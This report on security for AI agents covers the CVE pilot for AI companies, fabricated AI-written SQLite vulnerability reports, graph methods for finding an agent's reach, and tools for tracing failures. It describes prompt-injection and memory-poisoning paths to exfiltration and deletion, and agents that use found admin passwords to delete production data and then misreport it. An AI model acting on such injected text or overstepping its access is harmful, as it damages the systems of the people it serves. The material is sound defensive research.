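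A second project concerns flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the CVE Program has given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to assign identifiers to some flaws their models discover. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a formal review.

Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They may not assign identifiers for products whose suppliers are already CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). For other suppliers, they must explain that the supplier can choose its own CNA, and they can assign an identifier themselves after 72 hours if nobody else has. They must also consider how people use the product, and should not assign an identifier if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an unsupported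 or unrealistic installation.

The pilot could add many records about harnesses, connectors and their libraries, because AI models are good at finding faults in code. The pilot doesn't change the definition of a vulnerability, so a model that found a company's agent running without approvals still couldn't assign an identifier to that flaw.

### More reports than people can process

OpenClaw, a single agent, published 470 advisories in early 2026, or more than six a day. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Cisco estimates that the whole CVE catalogue was growing by 174 records a day at the time. OpenClaw's advisories were appearing at nearly 4% of that rate, although not every advisory deserves an identifier. Developers can publish an advisory before anyone has assigned a CVE identifier, so a company that watches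 only for CVEs may miss flaws that the supplier has already disclosed and fixed.

Most of the pressure on the system comes from AI tools that look for flaws in all kinds of software. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE identifiers in 2026 by early August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CISA was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said the first four months of the year brought an endless stream of inaccurate reports. Later reports were mostly valid, but the remaining errors were harder to spot.

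More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's forum on 30 July. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They described duplicates, invented details and long, polished reports of flaws that did not exist. AI also helped them write records and reproduce flaws, but many teams still ended up with a backlog. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and people with a heavy workload may have been more likely to attend, so it can't show how widespread these problems are.

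Reports about dependencies and abandoned projects are among the hardest to match with a CNA because it may be unclear who is responsible. A connector or skill that one person wrote and stopped maintaining could easily fall into this category. These reports can end up with a CNA of last resort, which assigns identifiers when no other CNA's scope fits. That CNA may have to decide from incomplete technical information that the supplier is too busy to check.

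People in the programme disagree about how serious the strain is. Gamblin argued at the forum that CVE exists to name flaws, so a larger catalogue does not mean that vulnerability management is failing. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told a conference in August that the programme "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a member of the programme's board, told another conference that she did not think the programme could keep up. The forum reached no clear consensus on how far to change the programme.

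### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new GitHub repository published dozens of vulnerability reports, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database. Several quickly received high severity scores in public vulnerability databases. Berger (2026) then checked the claims in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, written for the security company JFrog.

One report, CVE-2026-51302, described a memory error in version 3.41.0 of SQLite, but the function named in the report did not exist until 2025, well after that version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Berger built the official versions of SQLite and ran the attacks from six reports, and none of the attacks caused a crash. A broader audit of 55 advisories from the same account found that 54 were complete fabrications. The remaining one described a real bug but included unverified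 CVE details.

Not all 55 were published CVEs. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that some had already appeared on the CVE website and that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day of JFrog's analysis. The evidence that the flaws were invented is strong, because anyone can compare the reports with SQLite's code. It is less certain that AI wrote the reports. They cite functions that don't exist, which is a typical language model error, but the case for AI authorship also rests partly on a text detector.

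Under the assignment rules, CNAs should have reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, but according to Berger, no step in the process requires a working demonstration or a reproduction of the bug. The rule favouring assignment in doubtful cases is sensible when the main danger is a missing identifier, but it becomes riskier when plausible fake reports are very easy to produce. Berger warns that an AI agent responsible for fixing vulnerabilities might respond to a fake report by changing correct code.

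### Other public registries

Several public databases overlap with CVE or record things it leaves out. The EU Vulnerability Database is built around CVE identifiers, but Cybersecurity Dive quotes an official of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, denying that the database duplicates CVE's work. GCVE lists the Zed flaw as GCVE-0-2025-55012, the CVE number with a new prefix. OSV lists the Claude Code flaw under GitHub's own advisory number and gives the CVE number as an alias, so a flaw can have a public, searchable identifier without relying on CVE alone.

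The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, covers failures of AI models and systems, including bias and security problems. The AI Incident Database records events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, including the Replit deletion.

| Registry | Who runs it | What an entry describes | Who it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Vulnerability Database | ENISA | A flaw in a product | Organisations managing vulnerabilities, especially in the EU |
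| GCVE | CIRCL | A flaw in a product | Security teams that want a source besides the US-funded programme |
| OSV | Google | A flaw in an open-source package | Developers and makers of scanners |
| CWE's AI entries | MITRE | A type of weakness | CNAs, developers and makers of security tools |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A failure of a model or AI system | AI developers and auditors |
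| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | A harmful or nearly harmful event | Researchers and policymakers |

None of these is designed to record the combination of settings, credentials and connectors that one company has in place. The AI Incident Database could describe a deletion after it happened, but there would have been no reason to list the three developers' setup while their agents were still doing what the developers wanted.

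An agent-specific enumeration would name types of flaw, as CWE does, so that companies could describe their own cases in the same terms. OWASP's list of risks and the six APV patterns of Salomon and colleagues are early versions of such a list, but neither is as established as CWE in CVE records and security tools.

Some organisations concerned with agents are joining the CVE Program instead of competing with it. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI foundation has become a CNA and has acquired two specifications for AI agents. The foundation must follow the same rules as other CNAs, so it brings expertise in agents to the program without making private misconfigurations eligible for CVE identifiers.

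### Should CVE cover more?

The case for widening CVE is that security teams, suppliers and scanners already use it. The operators of a rival system would have to persuade them to check another source and would need their own staff to reject duplicates and fakes. CVE's definition of a vulnerability is also broad enough to allow some growth. Under its rules, social and technical changes may turn an accepted practice into a vulnerability, and the example given is changing attitudes to protocols that send data unencrypted.

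Attitudes to agents could change in the same way. A CNA might eventually decide that a product is vulnerable if one click removes every approval on a machine with production credentials, even though the supplier documents the option. If a consensus develops around such an issue, the CVE Program must consider updating its rules. An identifier could then push the supplier to redesign the option for all customers, which no customer could do alone.

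The case for recording each customer's posture is much weaker. CVE recommends disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the supplier need to act or assess their risk. One company's unsafe agent could cause harm, but usually only that company can fix it. Publishing the details would show attackers where to look, and the entry would list no version for other companies to search for. Such entries would also add work to a system that already has a backlog. A separate public registry would avoid burdening CVE, but it would still help attackers and be of little use to other companies.

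A better division would keep CVE for product flaws, including unsafe defaults, and use a shared public list to name types of unsafe posture. Companies would keep records of their own cases private. This would still leave out products that work as documented but encourage many customers to make the same dangerous choice. A separate registry would be most useful for these products, because other customers could check for the same setup even if the supplier refused to call it a vulnerability. The registry would need to validate reports and let suppliers reply, or it would soon attract the kind of submissions that SQLite received.

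## Finding out what an agent can reach

Public catalogues don't list a company's own combinations of settings, credentials and connectors, so the company has to find the dangerous ones itself. To do so, it must work out each agent's effective authority, meaning everything the agent can cause once enforced controls have had their effect. Salomon and colleagues make this the first stage in managing an APV. They would join evidence about configuration, identity, tools, environment, past activity and tasks, then confirm that the agent can reach a consequential effect. In outline, the work has four steps:

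1. List the components, including the agent, its tools, its credentials and the systems behind them.
2. Join them into a graph, with an arrow wherever one component can call another or pass information to it.
3. Search for paths that start from an ordinary task or untrusted text and end in a consequential effect.
4. Remove the paths that an enforced control blocks.

### A graph worked by hand

Suppose a retail company's coding agent looks up error messages on the web, runs shell commands without approval, and reads the sales database through a connector that logs in with a read-only account. The project folder contains a settings file with an administrator's password for the same database. The company wants to know whether the agent can delete a production table.

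The graph has six nodes: the developer's request, a web page, the agent, the connector, the shell and the database.

| Arrow | Evidence | Enforced control against deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Request → agent | Normal use | None |
| Web page → agent | The agent reads pages about errors | None |
| Agent → connector | The connector is in the harness settings | None |
| Agent → shell | Approvals are off | None |
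| Connector → database | The connector has its own login | The account is read-only |
| Shell → database | The password is in a file the agent can read | None |

Four paths lead to the database, because either the request or a web page can influence the agent, and the agent can then use either the connector or the shell. The read-only account blocks deletion through the connector, which removes two paths and leaves two:

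- request → agent → shell → database
- web page → agent → shell → database

The agent could take the first path by being overeager and the second because of a prompt injection. Deletion is therefore part of its effective authority, even though its only database tool can't delete anything. Instructing the agent never to delete production tables would leave both paths open, but an enforced approval prompt on shell commands would make both require approval.

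A control can block one effect and allow another, so the company has to repeat the search for each effect. Let V be the set of nodes, A the set of arrows, and B(e) the arrows on which an enforced control blocks effect e. The agent can cause e if the graph (V, A \ B(e)) still has a path from a starting node to the place where e happens.

Now suppose the company asks whether customer records could leave its network. The read-only account doesn't help, because it allows reading. The graph needs a seventh node for an outside server that the shell can contact, and more arrows for the data that tools return. This reveals a longer path:

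web page → agent → connector → database → connector → agent → shell → outside server

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes a real case of this pattern, first reported by the security company Snyk. One MCP server fetched web pages and another converted files to Markdown. Hidden instructions on a page could make the agent read a local file through the Markdown server and send its contents out through the web server, even though each call looked valid on its own.

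Ordinary code analysis misses such paths because the tools never call each other. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of one tool that writes files and another that executes commands. An analyst with the complete source code of both would find no link between them, because the model or the user chooses the order of calls at runtime.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where information came from and can go. In the retail example, the first would show that the agent is allowed to use the shell, and the second would show that a stranger's web page may have prompted a shell command. Deciding whether to allow the command requires both graphs.

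### From a list of parts to a list of powers

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a product, and security teams match it against CVE records. This overstates the danger because a product may contain a flawed library without running the flawed code. In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in a product's listed components can't be exploited in that product. They combined component lists with records of what ran and which policies were in force. In simulated agent systems, this produced up to 42% fewer false positives than matching alone. They did not test the approach on real deployments, so they present the result as evidence that it is feasible.

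An SBOM also leaves out most of what determines an agent's reach. It may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not that the agent can send email without approval. An agent bill of materials adds this kind of information.

Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose *AgentRiskBOM*, a structured file that records an agent's tools and permissions, prompts, memory, credentials, approval gates, logs and ability to delegate to other agents. For the software parts, the file refers to existing software bills of materials (SBOMs). They filled in the file for 13 open-source agents and scored how well different formats covered 16 kinds of information. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, an SBOM 1, and two formats for AI models 1.5 and 2. The comparison is weak evidence of quality, because AgentRiskBOM was designed to record most of the 16 kinds and the other formats were not.

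The file also gives each agent a risk score. When Dutta and Moharir calculated the scores by a second method, the two methods ranked the agents similarly (a correlation of 0.73) but gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. The scores may help a team decide which agent to examine first, but the labels are too unstable to use as a pass mark.

An agent bill of materials can be complete but wrong. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) released a format for such records, with a validator and 12 automated tests. A validator can check that a record is in the right form, but someone has to query the database to confirm that an account listed as read-only really is.

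*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to what happens while an agent runs. Its Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. The static layer contains the model, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Arrows between the layers record, for example, which decision selected a tool and which action wrote to memory.

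Li and colleagues wrote a plugin for OpenClaw that builds this graph in four steps. It extracts the static components from code and settings, turns logs into runtime nodes, and records points that ordinary logs miss, such as how OpenClaw assembles the context. It then joins these pieces and adds security details, such as where each input came from and whether the user confirmed an action. An auditor starts from a suspicious node, traces backward to its origin and forward to its effects, and checks the path against a rule.

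In one test, Li and colleagues disguised a deletion command as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted its own workspace. The graph connected the original message to the deletion. The researchers reconstructed all four of their staged attack scenarios, but they didn't report results for harmless runs, so the false-positive rate is unknown. The runtime layer is mainly useful for analysis after a failure, while the static layer matters more for predicting what an agent could do.

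### Finding paths in code and by rules

Writing an inventory by hand takes time and depends on what people remember to declare. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) present a program that builds the graph from an agent's source code. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email after an approval. AgentFlow draws the handoff as an arrow between the agents and puts the approval on the arrow from the operations agent to the email tool. It also records that information can pass between the agents.

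AgentFlow reports a risk when three conditions hold: text from a prompt can influence an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the influenced text can enter the values passed to that tool. In a test on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, it reported risks in 238 (4.4%), and over half of these involved sending data outside.

Two of the researchers then checked 100 reports by reading the code and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false positives, AgentFlow found a real path but misjudged the tool at the end of it. Thirteen of those tools could read files but not change or delete them, seven could only read from a database, and five were restricted tools such as calculators. Some of these could still matter in a real deployment because, as the retail example shows, read-only access can be enough for a leak if the agent can also send data out. The 73% figure therefore depends partly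 on which effects count as consequential.

The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risk, and found that it had missed risks in nine of them. The causes included custom code around commands and tools that a program attaches while running. AgentFlow covers only Python programs built with any of five frameworks, which excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

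Attack graphs offer another way to find paths. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, adapted MulVAL, an existing program that derives attack graphs from facts and logical rules. Their first example is a travel planner with three agents. The first reads the user's request, the second researches the destination online, and the third writes the itinerary. In simplified form, the rules are:

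- An agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a known weakness, and nothing cleans the input.
- The next agent may take excessive actions if the previous one is open to injection, its own model has a known weakness, and it can use the internet.
- The last agent may give false information if the previous one can take excessive actions and its own model can be misled by planted content.

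MulVAL applies each rule whose conditions are true and adds the conclusion to the facts. In this example, the chain ends with an itinerary that sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. If the developers add input cleaning to the first agent, the first rule no longer applies and the chain disappears from the graph. That result is too optimistic, because ATAG treats a guardrail as either present or missing, while many guardrails only make an attack less likely.

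Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on this planner and an automatic email responder. ATAG reproduced the attacks they had demonstrated on both, but they had written rules for those attacks. They didn't measure false positives, and they left larger systems to future work. The rules relied on a database of model weaknesses with only 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments.

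### Testing whether a path works

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that maps the components in an agent's code as a graph and marks possible weaknesses and existing guardrails. The program lists paths from outside input to sensitive operations, then tests each path on the running agent over several turns of a realistic task. It counts a vulnerability only if the run produces a security violation, and experts review the results.

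AgentLens derived 70 paths across five open-source coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE identifiers. The number of components with a possible weakness is a poor guide to how many dangerous paths an agent has. Goose had by far the most such components, 303 compared with 60 in Aider, but it had only 12 paths compared with Aider's 19.

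One of the flaws in Aider shows why the whole path matters. A project's README file presented the internal address of a cloud service as a link to documentation. The service gives servers information about themselves, which can include credentials. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching the page, but no component checked whether the address was internal. An analyst who noted only the approval gate might have considered the path safe.

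Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so the researchers also tested AgentLens on 20 known vulnerabilities in an older version of OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model it uses, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two on its own. The model may have seen some of these public flaws in training, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that memory doesn't explain most of AgentLens's success.

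| Method | Input | Output | Evaluation | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRiskBOM | Declarations about an agent | Record of its powers and a risk score | 13 agents; no false-positive rate | Anything nobody declared |
| Agent-BOM | Code, settings and records of runs | Graph of components and events | 4 staged attack scenarios; no false-positive rate | Steps that leave no record |
| AgentFlow | Python source code | Possible paths from prompts to tools | 27 of 100 checked reports false; risks missed in 9 of 100 other agents | Custom code and tools attached at run time |
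| ATAG | Description of the agents, known model weaknesses and rules | Attack graph with risk scores | 2 applications; no false-positive rate | Attacks that no rule describes |
| AgentLens | Code, settings and a running copy | Vulnerabilities confirmed by tests | 44 vulnerabilities from 70 paths; 15 of 20 known flaws found, with no false alarms | Paths that its tests fail to trigger |

All five evaluations used open-source projects, demonstration applications or laboratory installations. None tested whether a method would find the kind of evidence a company needs to identify its own APVs, such as a forgotten production password on a developer's laptop.

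### Why scans find too much and tests find too little

A static scan examines code and settings without running the agent. It can't determine which tools the model will choose, so it usually treats every route the code allows as possible. Some of those routes may require conditions that never occur together, or a check elsewhere may stop them. Scans can also flag harmless material as a weakness. Lv and colleagues ran a static scanner called Agent Audit on Langflow, a tool for building agents, and it reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. None of its findings in Langflow was exploitable, although three of its findings in Aider were.

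Tests on a running agent have the opposite problem, because they give evidence only about the paths they exercise. AgentFuzz, which sends an agent generated messages, confirmed three vulnerabilities in Langflow but none in Aider. It identified 171 possible call chains in Aider. After the researchers excluded the irrelevant ones, it generated 30 messages, none of which reached a sensitive operation. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow and eight in Aider, though AgentLens's developers ran the comparison.

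Tests can easily miss a path that an agent rarely takes. If one run takes the path with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a path that the agent takes in 1% of runs, that chance is 37% for 100 runs and 5% for 300. If the tests leave out the kind of task that leads to the path, p is zero and more runs won't help.

The reason a test failed to produce the harmful effect also matters. If the database rejected the deletion, a control blocked the path for that account. If the model never attempted it, the test provides no evidence about the control, and a different request or model might lead to another result. A tester can distinguish these cases by sending a prepared tool call directly, as Mellafe Zuvic did with the agent frameworks.

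A sensible procedure is therefore to use a scan to list candidate paths, test those with the worst consequences, and check the controls on them directly. Paths that nobody could confirm or rule out should stay on the list as unknown. For example, at least some of AgentLens's 70 paths did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability, but that doesn't prove they were safe.

### Tools, services and sub-agents missing from the graph

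An agent may discover tools only when it connects to a server, so an earlier inventory can't list them all. The model also reads the server's descriptions of its tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) covers attacks in which a false description changes which tool the agent picks or what values it passes, as well as malicious servers added to the agent's set of tools. One cautious approach is to treat each server as a single node that can do anything its credentials and network access permit. This overstates what the current tools can do, but the result stays valid when the server's owner adds another tool.

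Servers often call other services, which extends the path beyond what the company can see. Suppose an agent marks an order as returned. The order system then calls a payment service to issue a refund and an email service to notify the customer. The agent can therefore trigger refunds even though it only has permission to update orders.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes dealing with this by describing effects as well as permissions. Each service would certify a list of everything a particular call might cause, including effects on third parties. If κ(c) is the certified list for call c, the actual effects must always fall within it:

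Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c)

The list may include effects that can't happen, but it must not omit any that can. A company could then add the refund to its graph without seeing inside the order system. However, every service along the way has to supply an accurate list and keep it up to date. A service could avoid omissions by listing every conceivable effect, but the graph would then fill with false alarms.

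Sub-agents make it harder to determine what an agent can reach, because authority can both branch and merge. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that authority should shrink each time one agent delegates to another, but that delegation doesn't always follow a simple chain. Suppose a planning agent has one sub-agent that reads customer records and another that sends email. Neither can leak the records alone, but the planner can pass them from the first to the second. An analyst who checks each sub-agent separately would approve both. The graph has to include every agent that can exchange messages or share memory with the others, even if different teams own them.

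### Settings that drift after the inventory

Even an accurate graph describes the agent only as it was when someone collected the evidence. A developer may later add a connector, widen an account's rights or answer an approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again". Such changes, which Dutta and Moharir call "agentic authority drift", can extend the agent's reach without changing the model, the application code or the SBOM.

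The test of whether AgentRiskBOM could reveal drift used 33 changes to the records of 13 agents, such as removing an approval gate, turning off logging or adding a tool. A program compared the old and new records and identified every change correctly. However, comparing two structured files is easy. The experiment didn't test the harder task of making sure that a change on a developer's machine reaches the file at all.

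Two proposals would link the inventory to the agent's permission to act. In *AID-Guard* (2026), a maintainer lists every credential, network address, process and outgoing route that could produce a protected effect, and advances a version number whenever one of them changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes advancing a number whenever an agent's effective authority changes, and checking each consequential action against the current authority just before it takes effect. An agent that started a task under the old settings therefore couldn't rely on them to finish it.

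Both designs still depend on a person or program noticing the change. If a developer copies an administrator's password into a project folder and nobody updates the list, the version number stays the same and the graph lacks the most dangerous arrow. A company can reduce this risk by regularly collecting settings and searching for credentials on the machines themselves, then rebuilding the graph when anything differs. Between collections, it has to assume the agent may be able to reach more than the graph shows.

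## Tracing an observed failure to its cause

After a failure, an investigator has to work backward from a damaged system and perhaps a log of the run. The "cause" can mean the step that went wrong, the component that let the mistake take effect, or the standing condition that would let something similar happen again. Most research on agent failures is about steps, but an organisation that tracks lasting flaws mainly needs to know about the standing condition.

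### One log, three answers

In an earlier example, a developer asked a coding agent to clear out old test orders, and it also deleted orders from real customers. Suppose the log of that run has six steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent receives the request |
| 2 | It reads a project note explaining that the numbers of test orders begin with "T" |
| 3 | It decides to select every order with a total of zero |
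| 4 | It finds an administrator's password in the settings file |
| 5 | It runs a command that deletes 412 orders |
| 6 | It reports that the test orders are gone |

Of the 412 orders, 31 came from customers who had paid with gift cards. The agent made its mistake at step 3, where it had the right rule but used a different one. The damage occurred at step 5, when the agent carried out that decision. The harness let the mistake take effect by running a delete command without requiring approval. The standing condition was that approvals were disabled and the agent could read an administrator's password.

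A clearer note about test orders would prevent this mistake but leave the standing condition in place. That condition would have existed even if the agent had deleted only test orders and no step had gone wrong. According to *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), security anomalies do not necessarily come from a malfunction in the agent, and misconfigured MCP servers can lead to unsafe actions.

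### An incident framework and the records it needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate accidents. They treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sort those causes into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | In the deleted orders case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the software around the model | The harness ran the command without a check |
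| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The agent could use an administrator's account |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent read the rule for test orders and chose another |

"Cognitive" here describes the agent's visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The groups can overlap, and Ezell and colleagues recommend using whichever classification best helps investigators find a remedy. Investigators can use the framework to form hypotheses, but they need records to test them.

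Those records fall into three categories. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including the model's written reasoning and any outside text it read. System documentation should identify the exact model and software versions and list recent changes. Tool records should show what the agent tried to do, how it gained access, what errors occurred, and the state of the tool before and after. In the deleted orders case, the tool records would show which orders existed beforehand and that the agent got its access from a settings file.

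Ezell and colleagues suggest putting the less sensitive material in the incident report and sharing the rest with investigators on request. They cite Anthropic's default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. This limit is a problem for lasting flaws, because if a flaw has been present for months, the evidence of its earlier effects may already be gone.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information shows that the surrounding software stopped neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. It doesn't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to find out, though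 that reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) made finding the faulty step a measurable problem. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

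The labels follow a counterfactual definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. The experts judged from the logs what would have happened, and nobody reran the systems to check.

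Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the agent at fault most often (53.5%), and going step by step identified the decisive step most often (14.2%). For logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never identified the right step.

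The methods did better at identifying patterns across logs. In the one system with many logs, all three correctly picked out the agent that made decisive errors most often. This is encouraging for finding lasting flaws, since a flaw that affects many runs may show up in the totals even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

Accuracy has since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches 52.7% accuracy for the step and 72.3% for the agent on the same 184 logs. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the two papers average their results differently. Newer models account for part of the gain, since the original step-by-step method now scores 22.3% to 27.2% with them.

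DeFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose results it uses. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* while comparing two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The table was correct, so DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, which matched the human label.

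### Why high benchmark scores can mislead

DeFA scores much higher, 80.3%, on 300 text logs from the newer benchmark Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore much more certain than in the original dataset, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

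*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found strong evidence of this in one of the benchmark's agent systems. The benchmark's creators had inserted errors in a way that made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, so picking the last step with reasoning was enough to find the error in those runs. Models trained on these error labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

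DeFA doesn't train on the labels, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain its score. Still, the audit is a reason to be careful with claims such as *CoEvo-RSI*'s (2026) that attribution is nearly saturated on the benchmark's single-agent runs. On another benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that a simple word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but lost to it on natural failures (20.0% to 54.5%). A company investigating real incidents should give more weight to results on natural failures.

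### Rerunning the agent from each step

All these methods judge a log by reading it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, instead reruns the agent. The method keeps everything before step k as it was, has the same model choose again at step k, and lets the run continue. It repeats this K times. If b(k) of the reruns end badly, the estimated effect of step k on a run that originally ended badly is:

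effect(k) = 1 − b(k)/K

Take a support agent that reads a malicious message, looks up an order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. With 100 reruns from each step, the results might be:

| Step redone | Bad outcomes in 100 reruns | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40 | 0.60 |
| Decide on a refund | 40 | 0.60 |
| Issue the refund | 100 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 | 0 |

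The lookup was harmless, but it shows an effect because redoing it also makes the agent redo the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which here is the decision to refund. How clear an effect is depends on the number of reruns. If 40 of 100 reruns end badly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 50%.

Redoing one step at a time gives misleading results when two mistakes cause a failure only together. Suppose the agent makes each mistake independently 30% of the time. If one mistake stays in place, redoing the other step prevents the failure in 70% of reruns, so each step has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.40, but redoing both steps lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91.

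Shah divides the total with the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redoes the rest. Here v is 0.09 with neither step kept, 0.30 with one and 1 with both. A step adds 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 if it comes first and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 if it comes second. Each step's share is the average of these, 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. In Shah's simulation of such a case, the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third.

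Shah checked the estimates against simulated processes with known causes, so their accuracy on real incidents is unknown. Tools with real side effects are out of scope. To rerun the deletion of orders, for example, an investigator would need a copy of the database.

Resampling can also miss the cause of a lasting flaw. If a setup leads the agent to the same harmful action every time, every rerun ends badly and no step appears to affect the outcome. The investigator then has to change something other than the model's choice. Shah's program can also replace a tool's result, so the investigator could change the successful login to "permission denied" and see whether the agent still finds a way to delete the orders.

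### Judging repairs without a rerun

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and uses no reruns. In one example, a user asks why the agent used a value of 40 when the configuration specifies 42. The agent had assumed 40 at step 5 without checking, reused it at step 12, and presented a wrong result at step 20. SIRCA uses a language model to label these steps as the origin, propagation and manifestation of the error, then joins them into a graph that leads to the complaint.

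Next, the model proposes up to four repairs, such as reading the configuration at step 5. For each combination of up to three repairs, SIRCA removes the affected steps from the graph and calculates:

score = 0.50B + 0.35S + 0.15M − 0.03(n − 1)

B is the share of the error's paths that the removal blocks. S is how fully the repairs would resolve the complaint, M is how little they change, and n is the number of repairs. If one repair blocks every path and has S = 0.8 and M = 0.9, it scores 0.915. A combination of repairs qualifies only if B is at least 0.8 and S is at least 0.65. The final choice also depends on how responsible each step appears to be for the error.

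This works on systems that nobody can safely rerun, but the score is only a model's prediction about an untried repair. SIRCA found the exact step in 44.4% of the 126 shorter Who&When logs and averaged 26.9% across five models on the 58 longer ones. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on 50 telecommunications logs with real complaints and often several causes. It found at least one true cause in 47% of them, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes.

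Complaints are useful evidence because they identify a specific problem, but users complain only about what they notice.

### From failed runs to flaws in the harness

Finding the faulty step doesn't show what to change. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that most such systems can't turn a diagnosis into a structural improvement. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to turn diagnoses into improvements to the harness.

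The researchers began with about 57,780 issues, code changes and release notes from 30 open-source agent systems. A language model, with human checks, classified 26,174 of these (45.3%) as related to the harness. The researchers then sorted the flaws into seven layers: the execution environment, tools, context and memory, control of the run, logging, verification, and security. Flaws appeared in all seven, and 29 of the 30 systems had problems with control of the run, tools and logging.

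These figures show that developers often work on harness problems, but several of the 26,174 records may concern the same flaw, and most were probably not about security. The frequent logging flaws still matter to investigators because they can hide the evidence needed to diagnose other flaws.

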